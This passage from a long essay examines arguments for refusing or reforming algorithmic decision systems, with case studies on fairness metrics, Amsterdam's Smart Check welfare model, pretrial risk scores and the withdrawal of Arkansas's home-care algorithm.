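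Powles and Nissenbaum would start by asking whether to build a system at all. In a passage quoted in cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, they go on to ask which systems deserve to exist, who should build them and who decides. They also want society to keep the power to stop automated systems that do it too much harm. None of this amounts to refusal, because someone could ask all these questions about the hospital risk score and still decide to keep a repaired version.

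Chelsea Barabas spent six years on data projects about American courts and prisons. In *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022), she describes refusal as rejecting the problem a client has set, to make room for a better one. Defendants can rarely opt out of the systems that courts use on them, so Barabas wants well-placed researchers to turn down work on these systems in solidarity with defendants. She calls this "secondhand refusal", a term she takes from Ruha Benjamin.

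Her own team declined a state official's suggestion that it use court data to evaluate electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial. The researchers had been tempted, because the study might have won them access to other data. But James Kilgore, who organises against electronic monitoring, pointed out that a widely cited study of the same kind adjusted for 122 variables but left out employment, housing and the strictness of the supervising officer, which he considers among the main influences on reoffending. The court data had similar gaps, and the team feared that its results would hide the harm.

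On another project, the team had been trying to improve algorithms that advise judges on whether to release defendants. It kept using prediction but refused to apply it to defendants. After talking to community organisers, Prospect reports, the team modelled the judges instead and built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

Barabas also warns researchers against trying to prove harm with data, since proof rarely brings redress to people the state has injured. Her example is a study that Harvard's Access to Justice Lab launched in 2020, while Covid-19 was spreading through jails, to test whether having a lawyer at a first court appearance made release more likely. She thinks such studies take time and attention from more urgent change. The facial-recognition audits give her claim mixed support, since the software companies repaired their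 products but British police chiefs undid their own repair. That is roughly what she would predict, because her warning is about police, courts and prisons.

Researchers who refuse a system on behalf of the people it affects may misjudge what those people want. Some defendants, for example, might prefer a better algorithm to the judge they would otherwise face. Zong and Matias observe in *Data Refusal From Below* that discussions of refusal often take the standpoint of designers and policymakers.

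Another reply is that people can ask larger questions and still build systems. In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko calls AI conservative when it preserves the existing social order, and he counts most work on bias as conservative in this sense. He thinks the main loss is the alternatives that society gives up. But he recommends designing systems that counter inequality, so he shares the complaint about attention without concluding that people should build less.

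Researchers could test whether bias research crowds out the question of whether to build a system by checking if city councils and newspapers discuss withdrawing a system more or less often after a bias audit is published. Until someone does, the argument is a good reason to decide first whether a system should exist, but a much weaker reason to stop studying bias.

### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the simpler argument that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and "does not deserve its spot on the market". It accuses both critics and promoters of AI of assuming that the technology works. For example, a regulator who asks whether a hiring program treats groups equally often doesn't ask whether it can identify good workers.

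They started from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups. The last column of the table adds the remedy that seems to follow from each.

| Kind of failure | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Inferring criminality from a face | Refuse the task |
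| Engineering failure | A voice-recognition program that called 97% of English tests suspicious | Better design, testing and appeals |
| Failure after deployment | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches | Limits on use |
| Communication failure | An "AI" accounting service in which human accountants did most of the work | Penalties for false claims |

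The English tests show how serious a repairable fault can be. A testing company used the program to find students who had paid others to sit the exam for them, and Britain's Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

Only impossible tasks justify refusing a system permanently. The other failures justify taking a product off the market until someone fixes it, which is a reformist conclusion. Much of what Raji and colleagues recommend is therefore consumer protection. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

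The general argument that AI mostly doesn't work has lost much of its force. The leading models of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", partly because they doubted that the industry could get systems to carry out clearly stated objectives. That doubt is no longer a good reason to dismiss such fears. Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* still complains of the energy, water and labour that AI needs "to work as poorly as it does", but the complaint about resources would be just as serious if AI worked well.

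The argument from impossible tasks has held up better. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when the data have no plausible connection to what a program is supposed to predict, as with faces and criminality. A more capable model can't find a connection that doesn't exist. They call a task practically impossible when the necessary data are missing or unusable. Better models may overcome some of these problems. IBM's Watson struggled to extract the order of treatments from leukaemia patients' notes, but a current model might well succeed. No model can recover data on crimes that nobody recorded, however, so the objection to predicting crime from police records still stands.

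People who oppose a system only because it fails will have no objection once it works. Some critics will be in that position if Britain's replacement face-matching program does as well in use as it did in the laboratory. The arguments from purpose, entrenchment and attention do not depend on AI failing, and the argument from purpose gets stronger as a system improves.

### AI as a whole and concentrated power

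In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan extends the case for refusal to the whole field. He uses "AI" to mean the software together with the institutions that apply it and the beliefs that justify it, and he argues that this combination amplifies existing inequality. For instance, a government that is cutting services can use AI to decide, at scale, who gets what remains. He adds that in a deep social crisis the same methods would suit authoritarian movements. He argues that AI lends itself to solutions that lean toward fascism, though he does not call AI itself fascist. He thinks ethical principles, regulation, technical fixes and human supervision do little to limit the harm, so he proposes councils of workers and residents that could interrupt the use of AI and push for wider change.

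In a talk published by Data & Society, Yeshimabeit Milner similarly describes big data as an ideology about how decisions are made and who makes them.

In *Destroy AI* (2024), Ali Alkhatib, who writes about human-computer interaction, gives the clearest moral principle for refusing a system. Alkhatib argues that a system must have a compelling affirmative case for existing, and that making a violent system more humane does not provide one. The principle is less sweeping than the essay's title, because some systems could satisfy it. For example, a program that reliably caught a disease doctors miss would have a strong case, if its owner did not use it for something worse.

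Denise Utochkin would probably not make that exception. Utochkin studied the use of AI to diagnose type 2 diabetes at the University of Copenhagen and concluded that the only fair algorithm is one that nobody uses. According to *Why We Must Abolish A.I* (Donald, 2026), the university dismissed Utochkin for starting a campaign to abolish AI.

The case for abolishing all AI depends on showing that nobody could redirect it, as well as that it now serves the powerful. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues agree in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite, but they conclude that developers should build systems that support human creativity and cooperation. McQuillan also makes a small concession at the end of his book, that AI could be part of social change if it served common ownership instead of optimisation.

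People who share McQuillan's politics have also raised objections. Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that the harms long predate AI, so a shutdown would leave their causes in place. Nathan Schneider's review of *Resisting AI* likewise identifies the real enemy as the older structures of power that now use the technology. McQuillan can answer that AI is still worth removing because it amplifies these harms, even if their causes remain. Schneider's doubts about the remedy are harder to answer. He thinks popular assemblies have achieved little in recent years, and he gives most credit for resisting corporate AI to a conventional trade union, the Writers Guild of America. He also suspects that many users will not recognise their experience of chatbots in McQuillan's account.

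Alice Cecile, a programmer and environmentalist, accepts most of the charges against AI, including surveillance, lost jobs and carbon emissions. But in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) argues that people cannot uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. The point about invention is hard to dispute, since the methods are public and anyone can keep a copy of a model released for download.

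The claim about boycotts is more doubtful if the goal is to shrink the industry. Waging Nonviolence (2026) counts at least 142 groups in 24 American states organising against data centres. It cites a report that local victories that stopped or delayed these projects cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025. A delayed data centre may still open, so the lasting effect is probably smaller. Even so, local campaigns can make expanding AI slower and more expensive, which an abolitionist could count as progress.

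The loss of AI's benefits is a more serious problem for total abolition. A case against every use of AI has to cover the uses that help patients, disabled people or scientists, and compare each with whatever would replace it. McQuillan's evidence about welfare and policing, however strong, has little bearing on a tool that reads medical scans. His argument is much stronger against institutions using AI to sort people and ration services than against every statistical program.

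Some prison abolitionists want to use AI. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who were harmed and those who harmed them, as an alternative to punishment. The practitioners mostly wanted help with work outside the sessions, such as preparing agendas, writing educational material and producing statistics for funders. Some also wanted AI to record sessions and analyse their tone, which might trouble participants who have reason to fear surveillance.

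The researchers turned the practitioners' principles into twelve questions for judging a language model's answers. One asks whether an answer avoids words such as "punishment", and another whether it recognises when the criminal legal system would cause more harm. The researchers had not yet tested any models, so the study cannot show that AI would do the work well, and with only nine practitioners it cannot show how common their view is. It does show that a person can favour abolishing prisons and also want to use a chatbot for tasks such as writing an agenda. McQuillan could object that most of the models the researchers planned to test came from large companies, and that using them would add to those companies' power. The researchers intend to choose the simplest and most accessible model that meets the practitioners' needs, and they are considering one built on the community's own principles.

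## Risk scores in welfare and courts

Welfare offices and courts often use risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something the institution wants to prevent, such as making a false claim or missing a court date. Officials then investigate or detain people with high scores. More than 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use such scores to help decide whom to release before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

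### Why equal error rates conflict

American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants police will rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true, and Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the disparity was unavoidable because the program prioritized equal reliability.

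The reason is a piece of arithmetic that connects four quantities:

- **The base rate (p)** is the share of a group who would do the thing in question, such as getting rearrested if released.
- **The positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged people who would do it.
- **The false negative rate (FNR)** is the share of people who would do it but whom the program misses.
- **The false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of people who would not do it but whom the program flags anyway.

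FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The program correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1−p gives them as a share of the people who would have done nothing.

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 defendants, but the base rate is 50 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other.

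| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A harmless person in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A developer could lower the share of harmless people flagged in that group to 5 per cent and keep its flags equally reliable, but the program would then find only 100 of the 500 people it should flag. Alternatively, the developer could raise the other group's share to 20 per cent, but this would wrongly flag 120 more people and make half of that group's flags wrong.

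The formula shows that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no data or algorithm can equalise PPV, FNR and FPR across groups. A developer can still reduce errors for everyone. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates in the example fall to 5 and 1.25 per cent. The ratio is still four to one, because it depends only on the base rates, but far fewer people are wrongly flagged.

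Withdrawing the program does not remove the conflict either, because the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no decision, including a judge's, although a judge's error rates are harder to measure. An institution can also change the inputs to the formula. Rearrest rates depend partly on where police patrol, and a court that reminds people of their hearings can reduce the number who miss them. The harm from a wrong flag varies too, since the defendant might get a free ride to court or a week in jail.

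### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair risk score. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, screened welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of its investigations, and avoid bias.

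The program used 15 data points about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each data point added to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

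*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an eight-month analysis of the city's model by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned the totals.

The developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations chosen by city staff, so it could learn the staff's biases. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch citizens more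 often than others.

How unfair the first model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

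Dutch applicants did worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city decided to equalise the third, the share of each whole group that the program wrongly flags, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But this leaves the two groups with different false positive rates. The published figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data, and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones, warranted investigation. If the program had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each group, 25 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have been flagged, compared with 19 per cent of the Dutch ones.

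To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among those who had not, they did the reverse. On the stored data, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrong flags. However, the reliability of a flag became more unequal, and so did the false positive rates of full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

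A more accurate model can reduce several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The formula shows only that the measures cannot all be equal across groups. Reweighting old cases adds no information about applicants, so it is more likely to reduce one gap by widening another.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The program was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations, though the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve one as those flagged by caseworkers. In November 2023 the alderman in charge stopped the project, which had cost the city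 an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

Part of the failure looks fixable. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance because there were so few applications in each group. Members of the team wanted about another year of testing.

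The people Smart Check would have scored had objected much earlier. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It considered the program disproportionate given that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested building a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A fairer version of Smart Check would not have satisfied the council or de Zwart, because they disagreed with its purpose.

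The pilot gave the city good reason to stop using this model, which burdened more applicants without selecting them any more accurately. The pilot is weaker evidence against all such models. The city also went back to relying on caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. By early 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias, so its careful audit of the model had not led it to fix the process that replaced the model.

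### Seven flaws and a burden of proof

One failed pilot can't show whether risk scores in general are a mistake. Wang and colleagues try to make a general case against what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Programs that predict where crime will happen, some of which police have since withdrawn, fall outside the definition because they aren't used to make decisions about individuals. Smart Check fits it only loosely, since it was trained on investigators' judgments about applications already filed.

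The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences. They identify seven recurring flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A college offers help to a student who is likely to leave only because she is moving to another city |
| The program predicts a substitute for what matters | Courts want to predict crime, but their data record arrests |
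| The training data differ from the place of use | A court score overestimates danger where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance | The false positive rates of COMPAS for Black and white defendants |
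| Proper appeals cost much of the time that automation saves | Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, and many could not correct the data |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for kidney transplants gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

Wang and colleagues argue that a government or company that promotes a score as accurate, fair and efficient must at least deliver those three things. Because these flaws arise from the way such programs work, they say, people should presume that a new one will fall short unless its developer shows otherwise. They supply 27 questions for the developer to answer. They demand more from a public body than from a private firm, and more from a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, than from one that offers an opportunity.

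The rule resembles Alkhatib's principle that a system needs an affirmative case for existing, but it rests on more modest reasons. Wang and colleagues leave out objections to prisons or to the criminal justice system as a whole, because officials can say these problems are beyond their control. They argue instead that predictive optimization fails by its own standards. An abolitionist can use their rule to refuse a class of systems, and a reformist can treat it as a strict form of licensing.

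Wang and colleagues found support for all seven flaws in all eight systems, but their evidence on the life-insurance program Velogica was partial or circumstantial for every flaw, partly because its developer disclosed so little. Some of the flaws also affect human decision-makers. Judges struggle to predict crime too, and they know about past arrests rather than past crimes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, fails to fix the problem or causes other serious harm.

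Critics of risk scores suggest several alternatives. Officials could test whether an intervention works, use a simpler formula that people can check, or return to published categories such as age and occupation. For scarce goods such as research grants, they could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The critics admit that a lottery would be a poor way to set bail. They also recommend changing the institution, for instance by helping defendants get to court instead of detaining those predicted to miss their hearings.

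Some systems can meet the burden of proof. Liu and colleagues, including the four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used student data to decide whom to help. Graduation rates rose by seven percentage points, and a student who received advice unnecessarily lost little. This suggests that the presumption against predictive systems should be strongest where a high score leads to punishment.

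### Green's case against court scores

Green had earlier criticised data scientists for proposing reformist reforms. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) goes further, arguing that even a well-built risk score used in courts can get in the way of reducing imprisonment.

His most practical point is that adopting a score still leaves most decisions to officials. They choose what counts as high risk, and some programs put people in the highest category when as few as 3.8 per cent of people like them are rearrested. They can also change the rules later. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several released defendants who had faced gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score. In 2017 the federal immigration agency, ICE, changed its tool to recommend detention in every case.

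Green also objects that scores treat risk as a trait of individuals. When a judge learns that a defendant is high-risk, the obvious response is detention, but access to housing, health care and work might lower the risk for a whole neighbourhood. Scores based on old data can also hide the benefits of a reform. After a court starts sending text-message reminders, fewer people miss their hearings, but the scores still predict as many absences as before.

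His third objection is that scores make detention seem more legitimate. The Supreme Court did not accept until 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*, that a court may hold unconvicted people because they might commit crimes. A reformer who promotes a score as a fairer way to choose whom to hold has conceded that courts may detain people for this reason. Green borrows the phrase "losing by winning" for a legal victory that makes later change harder.

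Green connects the conflict between fairness measures to social inequality. Giving people with the same measured risk the same score is a form of colour-blind equality. But if past discrimination has raised one group's real risk of rearrest, treating equal scores equally continues that group's disadvantage. Even if developers correct data that exaggerate a group's crime because police watched it more closely, any real difference in risk will remain. Green concludes that no choice of formula will produce substantive equality, so reformers should change the conditions behind the difference and rely less on punishment.

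There is good evidence that officials can make a score serve their own purposes, though a reformist could respond by writing the threshold into law. Green's claim about legitimacy has weaker support. New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, and the same reform required judges to consider a risk score. The score may have made it easier for legislators to accept such a large change. Liu and colleagues caution that a score's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the reforms that come with it, so New Jersey is hard for either side to use as evidence.

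### Salib's algorithmic abolition

In *Abolition by Algorithm*, the legal scholar Peter Salib agrees with abolitionists that prison does serious harm, most of which reform cannot undo. But he cites evidence that indiscriminate cuts to police and prisons increase serious crime, and thinks voters were reasonable to reject them. He proposes using risk scores to release the safest people first, continuing until any further release would raise the crime rate above its present level.

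His estimate for people awaiting trial comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on New York cases and compared it with judges' decisions. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and police rearrested 62.7 per cent of those released. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of risk. In a simulation, using predicted risk to decide whom to detain reduced detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

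Nobody knows what the detained people would have done if judges had released them, so such simulations have to make assumptions about it. The lower estimate assumes that every detained person would have committed a crime, and even then detention could fall by 18.5 per cent. Salib calculates that the full range of estimates would mean about 82,000 to 185,000 fewer people detained across the United States.

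He reports an even larger effect for parole. New York's parole boards released 20 per cent of eligible prisoners. Using a model by Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus, they could have released 80 per cent with no predicted increase in violent crime, or about half under pessimistic assumptions.

Salib also thinks that the usual fairness measures give the wrong answer when a policy greatly reduces punishment. He imagines a country with a million prisoners, 33 per cent of them Black, where Black people are 12 per cent of the population. If their fair share of prisoners is also 12 per cent, there are 210,000 more Black prisoners than there should be. Using a risk score then reduces the prison population to 100,000, of whom 40 per cent are Black. Black people now make up a larger share of prisoners, but the excess has fallen to 28,000.

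In the example, injustice falls sharply even though the ratio worsens, but this depends on a 90 per cent cut in imprisonment, far more than the estimates for pretrial detention. If the population fell by 41.9 per cent and the Black share still rose to 40 per cent, the excess would fall only to about 163,000. With a cut of 18.5 per cent, it would increase to about 228,000. On these assumptions, using a score would have to cut the prison population by at least a quarter before it reduced the racial excess at all. The rise to 40 per cent is hypothetical, and a real score might not cause it.

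Salib calls his plan a non-reformist reform in Akbar's sense, because it shifts power away from the authorities that imprison people. The plan would do only partly well on the questions Critical Resistance asks about police reforms. It would greatly reduce the scale of imprisonment, but it would add a tool and strengthen the belief that locking up the right people keeps everyone else safe. Green would probably add that a future government could lower the threshold. Salib would guard against this by writing the policy into law, which is more reliable than trusting judges, but the next legislature could still change it.

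### What judges did with the scores

Salib's estimates assume that the program makes the decision, but American judges receive its output as advice and are free to disagree. Two randomised trials have measured the effect of this advice, both using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

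*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. In the table, "release" means the judge did not require cash bail. Some defendants counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, and some of those required to pay bail paid it and left.

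| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without the score chose release | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges with the score chose release | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| The program recommended release (in cases where judges did not see it) | 63.5% | 66.0% |

The score had almost no effect on the release rate in Dane County and a modest one in Utah. When Utah judges saw a recommendation for release, they still demanded cash bail in about 72 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent when they did not see the recommendation. Police rearrested about 17.1 per cent of defendants in the group with scores and 16.3 per cent in the other, based on the rates that Imai and colleagues publish for each combination of advice and decision. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the score spared some people in Utah cash bail without a clear increase in crime.

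The program recommended release in about two-thirds of cases in both places. If it had replaced the judges, cash bail would have become much rarer in Utah and more common in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate in Dane County. They also found that the program alone tended to do worse than the judges there, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judges, but it dates from 2024 at the latest, and current models may do better.

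These results support Green's view that a score does not by itself reduce imprisonment. They count less against Salib's plan, because he wants a stronger model and a threshold chosen to release as many people as possible. But they show that his plan depends on the program predicting better than the local judges, and a court would have to check that before handing over the decision.

Most of the evidence from ordinary use is also disappointing for reformists. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. In Kentucky, release increased at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016 because judges were "going back to their prior ways", as the law professor Megan Stevenson told The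 Intercept (2020). Green reports that judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from the recommendation based on the score 85 per cent of the time. He also cites evidence that decisions made with a score widened racial disparities in Kentucky.

At least one risk score has been a clearer success. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a score. Pretrial detention fell, apparently mostly among poor defendants, and violent reoffending did not increase, though non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. Results differ between places, and a score seems to help most where judges are willing to release more people.

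One likely reason judges override scores so often is that they face more blame for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining someone. The public hears about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but seldom about a detained one who would have committed no crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges weighing scores against bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. A more accurate score would not remove those pressures. A law that required release below a certain score would relieve judges of some of them, but the political fight would move to where to set the threshold, as happened in New Jersey.

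Imai and colleagues propose a different fix. An ordinary score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would be arrested either way. Bail would keep others from committing a crime, but would push a few into crime they would not otherwise have committed. A "triage score" would account for these differences and include a stated weight for the harm of imposing bail on someone who did not need it. The researchers have worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but have not built such a score for courts.

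The method would require officials to state how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. In the Utah data, the greater the harm assigned to cash bail, the better judges who had the PSA score tended to perform relative to judges who did not. If that harm is set high enough, the best policy is to release everyone, so a court that accepted that value would not need a score.

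## How systems are withdrawn, and what takes their place

A court that decides it doesn't need a score still has to stop using it, and someone still has to make the decisions the score informed. The people who first refuse a system, such as the patients or defendants it scores, usually can't switch it off. Their refusal leads to withdrawal only when a court, a legislature or the system's owner acts on it.

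Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against systems ranging from chatbots to police software. By the time they wrote, 24 of the systems had been through a withdrawal. They describe six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out:

- **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists, or that it is hurting them.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence about what the system does and who designed it that way.
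- **Dissemination.** They take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue.** The owner answers them, in public or in court.
- **Decision.** The owner or a higher authority repairs the system, leaves it alone or withdraws it.
- **Death.** The owner moves to something else, and some of the people harmed seek redress.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Until January 2016, nurses working for the state of Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced their judgment with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, which sorted people by diagnosis and by their answers to questions about their needs. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported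 that most people could now get fewer than 40 hours a week, compared with the old limits of 48 or 56.

Patients discovered the harm themselves. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes them calling "en masse" in 2016. Some were lying in their own waste, or had bed sores because nobody came to turn them. The campaigners' history of the case, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, puts the cuts at 20 to 50 per cent for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy.

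Nobody in the state government could explain the cuts, so it took a lawsuit, brought by seven recipients in January 2017, to find out what had gone wrong. During the case, advocates found that the company installing the formula had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, according to The Markup (2020). The mistake lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A programmer could have corrected it, but the lower limits on hours would have remained because they were state policy.

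Legal Aid held training sessions in 2017, and reporters covered the story. Legal Aid and the state communicated mostly in court. Legal Aid wanted Arkansas to go back to relying on nurses' judgment, but in June 2018 a federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that the official had been answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state.

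By then Judge Wendell Griffen had already barred the department from using RUGs. His ruling, on 14 May 2018, rested only on the department's failure to give the public proper notice of the change, and the ban would last only until it passed a valid rule. The department got an emergency rule approved the same week, but Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. The state supreme court later overturned the contempt finding. After the department held five public hearings and issued a permanent rule, Griffen let it use RUGs again in October.

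When the ban ended after less than five months, almost 2,400 applicants were waiting for help and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their yearly assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department said it had no lawful way to assess them, while Legal Aid said it could have used nurses. Either way, people went without care because the state had no substitute that all sides accepted.

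In January 2019 the state replaced RUGs with another algorithm, ARIA. The table compares the three methods, using claims by the campaigners and by the plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021).

| Period | Who or what decided | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2015 | State nurses, using their judgment | Up to 48 or 56 hours of care a week |
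| 2016–2018 | The RUGs formula | About half of recipients lost hours |
| From 2019 | A contractor's nurse asked set questions, and the ARIA algorithm assigned a tier | 30% of people found ineligible; 497 appeals in 2019 |

It isn't clear that the change reduced harm. People lost hours of care under RUGs, but under ARIA some of them became ineligible for the programme. During the RUGs years, the state increased the hours of one plaintiff, Ginger Elder, three times, to about 30 a week. In 2019 the state found her ineligible after an ARIA assessment, and she lost her care for two months.

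In *ARChoices Update*, an email to people following the case, De Liban (2019) counted more than 85 calls to Legal Aid in nine months, mostly from people about to lose their care. Legal Aid won new assessments for most of those it helped. But De Liban complained that the department kept no consistent record of how many people it cut off or how much their hours changed. Without that record, nobody can properly compare ARIA with RUGs, or either system with the nurses.

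Elder and two others sued because the state had cut their care while their appeals were pending. Arkansas settled in 2023 for $460,000, with $120,000 going to each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The suit was over the replacement algorithm, although Johnson and colleagues present the money as compensation for the first one. The settlement also made benefits continue automatically during an appeal. This change to the rules around the algorithms was one of the clearest gains from seven years of campaigning against them.

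When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers took over again. Arkansas instead withdrew one algorithm and installed another to do the same job, so campaigners have a reason to state in their demands what should replace a system.

### What speeds up or blocks a withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues compared the fast withdrawals with the slow ones and found seven factors that seemed to matter.

| Factor | Helps withdrawal | Slows or blocks it |
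|---|---|---|
| Who encounters the system | Customers use it directly | An agency uses it on people who may not know |
| Purpose | The owner states it, so critics can dispute it | The owner keeps it vague |
| Dependence | The system stands alone, like a chatbot | Other procedures rely on it |
| Notice | The owner announces it before use | The public finds out months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only officials can run it |
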